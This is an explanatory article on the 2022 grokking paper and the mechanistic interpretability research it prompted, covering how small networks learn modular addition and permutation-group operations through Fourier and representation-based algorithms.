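# How the grokking paper co-authored by Vedant Misra shaped mechanistic interpretability

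## What the 2022 grokking paper observed

In January 2022 Alethea Power, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra published a short paper about small neural networks learning tables of arithmetic. A network would fit every example it trained on and still do no better than chance on examples it had not seen. Most researchers would have stopped training at that point. When training continued for hundreds of times longer, the network eventually got nearly all the unseen examples right. The team called this delayed jump grokking, after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something so thoroughly that one becomes part of it.

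The researchers discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), Power told a conference in September 2022 that a team member had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop a run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Burda and Edwards, who wanted to know how many sums a language model must see before it can add, left some experiments running for days instead of hours. The two accounts are compatible, and Misra appears in neither.

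The paper lists Misra's affiliation as Google, with a note that Misra was at OpenAI when the work was done. An earlier version lists OpenAI. That version was for *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop held on 7 May 2021 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. OpenAI released the code under all five names. In the Google Research staff profile *Vedant Misra*, Misra mentions having overseen the Algorithms and Reasoning teams at OpenAI. None of these sources separates Misra's contribution from that of the other four authors.

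### A table with blanks

A binary operation takes two elements and returns a third, as addition takes 3 and 4 and returns 7. If the set of elements is finite, the whole operation fits in a table with one row and one column per element. Power and colleagues trained a network on some of the cells and tested whether it could fill in the rest.

The paper's main example was division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock face. Dividing *a* by *b* modulo 97 means finding the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*, after wrapping. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The table has 9,312 cells, because there are 97 choices for *a* and 96 for *b*, which cannot be zero.

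The network receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing about the symbol for 49 indicates that it is a number or that it comes after 48. The network can learn about division only from how the symbols combine in the cells it is trained on. The paper includes a puzzle that puts the reader in the same position, asking them to guess the operation from a table filled with English, Hebrew and Greek letters.

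The network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, or weights: the numbers that training adjusts. For comparison, the language model GPT-3 has 96 layers. Given an equation with its answer missing, the network produces one score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

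probability of answer *c* = exp(logit of *c*) / sum of exp(logit) over all answers

The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Accuracy only measures how often the correct answer has the highest probability. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the example counts as fully correct but still has a loss of about 0.5. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

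Researchers compute both quantities on the training data, which are the cells the network learns from, and on the validation data, which are the cells held back. A network has overfit if its accuracy is high on the training data but low on the validation data, and it has generalized if its accuracy is high on the validation data.

At each training step, an optimizer moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the training loss. The common optimizer Adam sets the size of each weight's move from the recent history of that weight's gradients (the slopes of the loss). AdamW is Adam with weight decay added as a separate operation. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient updates keep restoring its size. This tends to reduce the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights as the square root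 of the sum of their squares.

### A thousandfold delay

In the main run, the team trained the network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy showed little improvement before 100,000 steps, so a run stopped at 50,000 would have suggested that the network could not learn division. Validation accuracy came close to perfect only near 1,000,000 steps.

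The word "sudden" can mislead here, because the paper plots steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes the late rise look steep. The stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is nine times as long as everything before it. The distance between the two accuracy curves is more striking than the steepness of the second.

In some runs, the validation loss fell a second time, tens of thousands of passes through the data after the training loss had become very small. This resembles double descent, a known pattern in which error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a network grows or trains for longer. The team thought grokking might be a separate phenomenon, partly because the second fall came so late and partly because validation accuracy, unlike validation loss, never fell before it rose. According to MIT Technology Review, Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues later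 argued that grokking and double descent are aspects of one phenomenon.

The network is large enough to memorize the whole table, so a lack of capacity does not explain why it learns a rule. The team tested something close to this by replacing the answers in up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. No rule of arithmetic yields the corrupted answers, so a network can only fit them by storing them one by one. Every run still reached 100% training accuracy, and the number of corrupted equations did not considerably affect when it did. Corrupting up to about 1,000 equations also did little harm to generalization, though corrupting more hurt it badly.

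(Reaching 100% does not mean staying there. Quanta Magazine describes a later experiment at the University of Maryland in which a network first memorized random errors and then, once it had grokked, gave the correct answers even for the equations it had seen with wrong ones.)

### Less data, more time

Ordinarily, a network trained on less data is less accurate on new examples. In these experiments, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of dataset sizes, but networks with less data took longer to reach it.

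The team measured this on a second kind of table, for the permutation group S5. The group's elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and its operation is doing one rearrangement after another, so the table has 14,400 cells. When the training set was near 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the typical time to generalization by 40–50%. If "1%" means one percentage point of the table, and the rate held from 30% down to 25%, generalization would take five to eight times as long. This helps explain why such a large effect had gone unnoticed, since the delay is easy to overlook with plenty of data and longer than anyone would wait with too little.

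Weight decay had the largest effect of the changes to training that the team tried. On S5, it more than halved the data needed to generalize within 100,000 steps, compared with most of the other interventions. The time to generalize rises steeply as data shrink, so a method that only sped up generalization would also appear to save data. The comparison therefore does not establish how weight decay helps.

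The authors conjectured that flatness might explain grokking. A region is flat if small changes to a network's weights barely alter the loss, and sharp if they alter it a lot. Training usually uses random batches of examples, which adds noise that might move a network from sharp regions into flat ones, where solutions may be simpler and generalize better. The team trained many networks on S5 from different random starting points, stopped when about half had generalized, and compared sharpness with validation accuracy. The rank correlation was about −0.80, so networks in sharper regions tended to do worse on unseen cells. The association is strong, but it comes from one dataset, and the team called the investigation preliminary. It doesn't show whether flatness causes generalization or whether the solutions that generalize merely happen to be flat.

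Within days of the paper, Millidge also offered an explanation in the blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022), calling it "mostly speculative intuitions". The idea was roughly that training keeps drifting at random among the many weight settings that fit the data until it reaches one that generalizes.

### Circles and cosets

The team looked inside the trained networks once, by plotting their output weights in two dimensions. The output weights are a list of numbers for each possible answer. In its last operation, the network compares its internal result with each list, and the closer the match, the higher that answer's logit. Answers with similar lists get similar logits, so the arrangement of the lists indicates which answers the network treats as related.

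For modular addition, the numbers formed a circle, the natural shape for arithmetic that wraps around, though nobody had given the network that information. For S5, the plot showed clusters that were cosets. A coset is the set produced by combining every member of a subgroup (a set of rearrangements that is closed under combination) with one fixed rearrangement. The cosets of a subgroup divide the whole group into blocks of equal size. The simplest case is the division into even and odd permutations, with 60 of the 120 in each block.

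These plots are good evidence that the networks had learned real structure, since there is no reason for memorizing individual cells to produce a circle. They are much weaker evidence about how the networks calculate. A circle of output weights is compatible with any procedure that ends by selecting a position on a circle, and the plot doesn't show how the network gets from *a* and *b* to that position. Quanta Magazine describes two different algorithms, both found in trained networks, that share the same circular picture. Researchers later disputed whether S5 networks calculate with cosets or only end up with answers grouped that way. Power and colleagues named no algorithm for either task.

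### Why interpretability researchers wanted this network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's weights and activations (the values it computes on a given input) to work out what algorithm it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published two weeks before the grokking paper, compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

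The unit of study was the circuit, a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had studied circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In their strongest example, they traced how earlier neurons feed into a family of neurons that respond to curves, and worked out a procedure for detecting curves from the weights. They then set weights by hand to carry out that procedure, which produced neurons that behaved much like the originals. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They acknowledged that they did not know the role of many smaller weights, that they could not fully rule out that the neurons sometimes responded to something other than curves, and that the field had no shared way to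 judge whether an interpretation was right.

A network that has learned division modulo 97 avoids several of these difficulties. A researcher can list all 9,312 divisions and their correct answers, whereas nobody can list every possible image or write down exactly what a curve detector should do with each. The mathematics is old and well understood, so a researcher has some idea of what an algorithm for it might look like. The network's 400,000 weights are also few enough to examine in detail.

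The grokking results also came at a good time for interpretability research. Elhage and colleagues had limited their analysis to transformers with at most two layers, built only from attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the input. Ordinary transformers alternate attention with layers of neurons called MLP layers. The group had had "much less success" with these, which they called a major weakness of their work. With a small transformer trained on a mathematical task, researchers could try again with MLP layers included and have a better chance of recognizing what the model had learned.

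Halfway through the main run, the network already gets its training cells right. By the end, it also gets the unseen cells right. Grokking therefore lets a researcher compare the same network before and after it generalizes, with training accuracy held constant, which an ordinary small network doesn't allow.

Knowing the correct answer for every input does not reveal how a network computes it. A lookup table with every cell filled in gives the same outputs as a network that has found a rule, and any number of different rules could produce them too. Checking all the outputs therefore shows that a network is correct, but identifying its algorithm requires evidence from its weights and activations. The task's small scale is another limitation. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is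 "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do.

According to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), attempts to recover a network's entire algorithm had tended to focus on toy models trained on modular addition, greatest common divisors or finite group operations.

Interpretability researchers wanted to know what a network learns when it groks and why it learns it so late. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on modular addition learn an algorithm built from sines and cosines. Weight decay was the obvious candidate to explain the delay, because it had helped so much on S5, and Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their own networks without it or similar regularization. But the run that made grokking famous, which trained for a million steps on the division table, used Adam without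 weight decay, so an explanation that depends on weight decay must also account for what took its place in that run.

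## Reverse-engineering a network that learned modular addition

Nanda and colleagues simplified the problem by choosing addition modulo 113 and a transformer with one layer instead of two. Its input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign. Four attention heads bring information about *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign, where 512 MLP neurons process it. Each neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The output weights then convert the result into a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

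The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs. Each epoch was a single training step that used all the training pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. In 575-lab's independent reproduction, *Grokking on modular addition*, the network got more than 99% of its 3,830 training pairs right by epoch 136, then stayed near chance on the unseen pairs for thousands of epochs.

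### Adding by rotation

The algorithm the team found treats addition as rotation. If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, each corresponds to an angle. Turning by the angle for *a* and then by the angle for *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*. Angles repeat after a full turn, just as the sums wrap around at 113.

The network represents angles by their sines and cosines. Its embedding, the table that converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/P, where P is 113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The wave repeats *k* times as *a* runs through the 113 numbers. The attention and MLP layers then combine these values using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

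cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare the result with every possible answer *c*:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when *c* is the correct answer. The network adds up these cosines at several frequencies, giving each frequency its own weight. The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

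The angle-addition step is the hardest for a network because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, and a table of weights can only scale its inputs and add them. An attention head can multiply because it mixes information from *a* and *b* in proportions that depend on *a* and *b*. Two of the four heads did this, each mainly at one frequency. The other two together amplified the embedding's waves. The MLP neurons did much of the remaining multiplication, using the bend at zero in their activation function to approximate a product.

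A smaller case shows why the network needs more than one frequency. Take P = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. The sum is 7, which wraps around to 2. The scores, with equal weights on both frequencies, are:

| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from *k* = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score from *k* = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

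Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but by a margin of only 0.69. Together they give a margin of 2.5, because the wrong answers that score nearly as high at one frequency score lower at the other.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as that one, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 3,000, which would take large weights. Adding frequency 35 separates the two clearly, because the same wrong answer scores −0.990 there. Answers that are wrong by 16 still score above 0.96 at both frequencies, but their score at frequency 52 is negative.

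### Testing the explanation

The first clue was that the trained network was periodic throughout. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. With 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies, and a list with no pattern would need nearly all of them. The embedding had substantial components at only six, five of which mattered later in the network. The attention patterns and neuron activations also repeated at regular intervals, and 20 wave components accounted for nearly all of the logits. An unstructured lookup table would be very unlikely to have this regularity. But the periodicity, like the circle in the original grokking paper, doesn't explain how the network combines *a* and *b*.

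The output weights gave more direct evidence. The table that links the 512 neurons to the 113 logits could have had up to 113 independent directions, but it was almost entirely built from ten, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. What remained was less than 0.55% of the table's size. The team then checked what the neurons supplied along each of these directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, it was approximately

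44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal and opposite, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, a single wave in *a* + *b* explained 93–98% of the variation. The neurons therefore already contain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, rather than merely carrying *a* and *b* separately to the output.

The team tested whether each neuron worked mainly with one of the five frequencies. They approximated each neuron's activation using only sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of those terms. For 433 of the 512 neurons, this formula explained more than 85% of the variation. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 also affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency. The network therefore does its five calculations largely in separate groups of neurons, though the other 79 neurons fit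 this description less well.

All of this evidence is based on resemblance, and a network might contain waves that it doesn't use. The team tested whether this network used them through ablation, which removes or replaces part of a computation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits increased the loss substantially, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When the team removed the ten output directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The network therefore depends on the waves, and not on some other mechanism that the team had missed.

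The 70% improvement was small in absolute terms. The loss fell from about 0.00000024 to 0.00000007, and the network was already getting every answer right. The result matters because it suggests that the discarded components were noise. These logit ablations test what reaches the output more strictly than they test how the neurons produce it. This limit became important when other researchers found a different algorithm that uses the same kind of waves.

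Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used different sets of three or four key frequencies and responded to ablation in the same way. When the team replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, the embeddings were not limited to a few frequencies. At the lowest dropout rate, the cosine formula explained only 71–74% of the variation in the logits.

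### What happens before the jump

Once the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance and are causally linked to it.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when the logits are reduced to a constant and the waves at the key frequencies. If it is low, the Fourier algorithm already works on its own.

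Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread across all the frequencies, so the removal should do little harm to a network that relies on memorization and much more to one that relies on the Fourier algorithm. Excluded loss therefore indicates how much the network relies on the algorithm to fit its training pairs.

In the main run, these measures divided training into three phases:

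| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves barely move while the network changes how it computes the correct answers for its training pairs. This steady progress counts against Millidge's idea that the network drifts randomly.

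Test accuracy jumps after the circuit has formed because the network's logits are the sum of a memorized part and a calculated part. On a training pair, both raise the right answer's score. On an unseen pair, the Fourier circuit still does, but the memorized part adds arbitrary scores that can outweigh it. The circuit can therefore grow without visibly improving accuracy until this interference is weak enough. The team found that keeping only the key frequencies partway through training improved accuracy, which means the network could generalize before it had removed the interference.

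According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay causes the cleanup. Both solutions fit the training data, but the Fourier circuit does so with smaller weights. Once the circuit works well, the memorized solution barely lowers the training loss, and weight decay shrinks it away. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. Better evidence comes from a network that was trained without weight decay and failed to grok. Its excluded loss did not rise, so it probably never formed the circuit. In this setup, weight decay seems to help build the circuit as well as remove the memorized solution.

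The amount of data matters too. When the team trained the network on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalized immediately. A memorized solution becomes more complex with every additional pair, while the Fourier algorithm does not.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case of hidden progress, in simpler networks without attention. Some of these had trained on so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of sums right. The researchers extracted the phase of each wave in the weights (how far it is shifted) and put the phases into an idealized model, which got 95.8% right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The phases contained a lot of information about addition, but the researchers supplied the rest of the idealized model, so its accuracy overstates how much of a working algorithm the original networks had.

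Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, that their measures apply only to small networks on this task, and that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. The two measures also depend partly on hindsight, since the team identified the key frequencies from the trained network. They mention a variant that avoids this by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, but it would not predict the timing of the jump either.

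### Why some frequencies win

Different random starting weights led to different key frequencies, so the frequencies seem to depend partly on chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how this could happen inside a single neuron. They used a 512-neuron network with no attention, trained on addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies.

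A neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all 11 frequencies. During training, the frequencies grow at different rates until one dominates, usually one that starts with a large amplitude and well-aligned input and output waves. Both *a* and *b* pass through the same input wave, so their sum includes its phase twice, and the waves are aligned when the output phase is twice the input phase. If D is the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase, the growth rate depends on cos(D), which is largest when D is zero. Growth also speeds up as a frequency's amplitude increases, so a small early lead can be enough for it to dominate. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Their main proof covers a simplified case with small starting weights and neurons that square their input.

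A single neuron is inaccurate because, besides the winning wave, it contributes unwanted waves that depend on its phase. These mostly cancel when many neurons have evenly spread phases. In the simplified network, even perfect cancellation leaves two smaller peaks, at *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the wrong answers 1 and 3 would therefore score higher than the other wrong answers, though still well below the correct answer, 2.

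To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with weight decay. The network first memorized its training data with a cluttered version of the Fourier solution, in which each neuron's weaker frequencies were still growing alongside its dominant one. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies while the dominant one kept growing, and the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main influence on training, and accuracy slowly approached 100%.

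This account does not transfer directly to the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. In He and colleagues' smaller network, all 11 frequencies survived because different neurons kept different ones, whereas the transformer kept only five of its 56. Pruning within neurons doesn't explain why most frequencies disappear from a whole network. The overall size of the weights was also still growing when the smaller network began to generalize, but in the transformer it was already falling during circuit formation.

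*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts the ablation evidence but argues that earlier studies have not fully explained why training produces waves at all. It objects to a theory that starts by splitting the weights into Fourier components, because this presupposes that those components are relevant. He and colleagues split the weights this way, so their explanation of why waves emerge is weaker than their explanation of which wave comes to dominate.

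### How the field received the result

Looking back, Nanda thought the project's main contribution was proving that researchers can reverse-engineer a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. Nanda also saw it as a recruiting success, and knew of at least one mentee who had entered the field because of it. But Nanda thought people overrated both the algorithm and the explanation of grokking. The techniques were highly specific to modular addition, and grokking requires just the right settings and a great many passes over the same data, so it can be a misleading guide to how language models learn.

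Evidence of influence also comes from people other than Nanda. ARENA, a course that trains people for AI safety research, has a section on grokking and modular arithmetic. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, used that section to replicate the paper with a fellow learner and found this harder than the rest of the course. Kolber (2025), in *Grokking*, presented the paper at Heidelberg University. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) describes grokking as a phenomenon driving recent interpretability research on arithmetic. He, Doshi and colleagues, in *Learning to grok*, used collections of modular arithmetic tasks to study in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input. Eric Michaud of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that the grokking setup was "like a good model organism" for deep learning. These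 examples are good evidence that people teach the result and build on it. But most of the follow-up work also uses small networks and arithmetic, so it provides little evidence on whether the method helps with larger models.

Researchers disagree about the value of such toy tasks. Google PAIR, a Google research group that published an interactive explainer on the subject, calls modular addition "the fruit fly of grokking" but cautions that it isn't yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models. *An Interactive Introduction to Grokking and Mechanistic Interpretability* expresses less confidence that crisp explanations of more complex models will be possible, since even this simple case "wasn't trivial". Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field overall, urges researchers to analyze problems that matter in themselves.

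Modular addition differs from most uses of neural networks in more than size. Nanda's team did not know which algorithm they would find, but they could recognize it because the mathematics was familiar. People mostly use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, where coming up with a plausible hypothesis may be the hardest part. Still, toy tasks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the answer is known. If a method cannot find the Fourier algorithm in a network that uses it, there is little reason to trust the method on a network that nobody understands. But passing this test doesn't show that a method will work at scale.

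*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists Nanda under a different approach, "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering".

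## Whether other networks learn the same algorithm

Nanda and colleagues studied one network in detail and checked four others trained on the same task. How far their findings generalize depends on universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues had supported this hypothesis by finding curve detectors in many image-recognition networks. If universality holds, lessons from small networks should transfer to the large ones people use. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that if it fails, researchers should focus more on automated methods that can interpret large models directly.

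To test the hypothesis, they needed many related tasks with known answers. They found them in group theory.

### Addition as matrix multiplication

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing when combined with another, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The five rotations that leave a regular pentagon looking the same form a group: turns of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 fifths of a circle. As in the Fourier algorithm, combining turns works like modular addition, here modulo 5.

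A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For example, a rotation by the angle θ has a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). This representation is irreducible, which means that it cannot be split into smaller independent parts, because no line through the center stays in place under every rotation. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations.

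Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use them to combine any two elements *a* and *b*:

1. Convert *a* and *b* into their matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of *c*, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the score.

If *c* is the right answer, multiplying the matrix for *ab* by the inverse of the matrix for *c* gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos θ, so the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)). Apart from the factor of 2, this is the wave that Nanda and colleagues found at each key frequency. Their Fourier algorithm is a special case of this algorithm, and choosing a key frequency means choosing an irreducible representation.

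The permutation group S5, which consists of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, is a harder test because the order of the two inputs matters. Its simplest useful representation is the sign, which is 1 for even rearrangements and −1 for odd ones. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its trace is the number of objects a rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer that is wrong by a single swap scores 2.

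### One family of circuits, many choices

The main S5 network had a single layer of 128 neurons and no attention. The sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits, and keeping only those two components lowered the test loss by 70%. The embeddings had only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrix.

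The neurons also contained the multiplied matrix for *ab*. It accounted for only 11% of the variation in the neurons that worked with the standard representation, and the separate matrices for *a* and *b* accounted for most of the rest. But when the team removed the *ab* component, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, much worse than guessing, while removing the separate components made no difference. The network clearly depends on something equivalent to the product, but this doesn't show how its neurons calculate it.

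The team then trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four random seeds for each. All of the networks relied on a few irreducible representations, but not always the same ones. Across 50 S5 networks, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Some networks learned other representations or more than two, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

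Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of universality. Weak universality means that the same principles describe every network, though how each network implements them is somewhat arbitrary. Strong universality means that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. The team found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. They could not explain why networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than the other four-dimensional one. Since both have the same dimension, size alone could not account for the preference.

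### The same networks, explained with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the S5 setup and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices. Instead, the inputs to almost every neuron were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup, the same kind of blocks that Power and colleagues saw in their 2022 plot.

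In this account, a typical neuron checks something like whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some intermediate position, and the second moves whatever is in some intermediate position to position 5. The combined rearrangement passes the check if these two intermediate positions match. To compare them, the neuron gives the five positions values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts one value from the other. The result is zero only if they match. Because the neuron outputs only positive results, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to catch the negative ones. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and together these checks identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

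The matrix multiplication and coset accounts predict similar logits. The trace in the standard representation depends on how many objects the candidate answer and the right answer send to the same place. A network could compute that number by multiplying matrices or by counting the checks on which the two answers agree. The logits that Chughtai and colleagues presented as evidence for matrix multiplication therefore also fit the coset account.

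Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 S5 networks. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that was not concentrated on cosets left accuracy unchanged, and in the other two accuracy fell to 99% and 98%. They also altered the circuits, and the effects matched their predictions. For example, they predicted that reversing the signs of both inputs would do no harm, because opposite values would still cancel, but that reversing only one would ruin the calculation.

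### Why the ablations did not settle it

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 more S5 networks and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the networks that fit their explanation, all 25 checks use the same five values for the intermediate positions.

Each candidate answer sends five objects to five positions, so it corresponds to five of the 25 checks. The network lowers the candidate's score by the outputs of those five checks. All five outputs are zero for the right answer, and if the five values are all different, at least one output is positive for any wrong answer. Because the values are shared, the penalty depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, regardless of the input pair.

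The explanation combines the two earlier ones. The standard representation's matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and measuring those vectors along a single direction gives the five shared values. Any neuron input that belongs to one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets must have this form. Both earlier teams had identified real properties of the neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons worked together. The explanation also solves the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The standard one needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons, whereas the other needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons.

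The ablation experiments show that the researchers found the right part of the network, but not that they described it completely. When Stander and colleagues kept only the coset neurons, those neurons retained all their other properties, including the shared values missing from the coset account. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the key representations, they also kept whatever mechanism produced them.

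The more specific interventions had a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be correct there. The results still went in the same direction:

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
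| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise centered on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centered on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues had considered it especially strong evidence for their explanation that the loss fell when they let neurons output the absolute value of their input instead of replacing negatives with zero. The same change also lowered the loss for addition modulo 53. The result is weak evidence for their explanation if rival explanations also predict it.

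Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which uses the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input pair, it calculates the margin by which this network's logit for the right answer exceeds its logit for any wrong answer. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The real network's accuracy is therefore at least the share of input pairs that pass.

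Checking all 14,400 pairs showed that the networks were 100% accurate and took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to 100% with less computation. The program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Among the 55 networks with no visible departure from the new explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

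A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters. A guarantee of zero is harder to interpret, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. But when they examined the networks for which their own account got a zero, they found that many lacked some of the 25 checks or did not share the same values across checks. All of these networks had the properties that the earlier papers described, so the earlier tests would not have revealed the difference.

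### Clocks and pizzas

There was a similar dispute about addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. The clock requires attention to multiply information from *a* and *b*. In one network, they fixed the attention so that it could not do this, and the network still learned to add.

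It also places the numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. The midpoint of *a* and *b* lies on a line through the center, and the direction of that line depends only on *a* + *b*. Each possible sum therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is why the team called the algorithm the pizza. At a given frequency, the two algorithms produce these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

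pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the center itself, so the distance is zero and the midpoint has no direction. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, each with a different frequency. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

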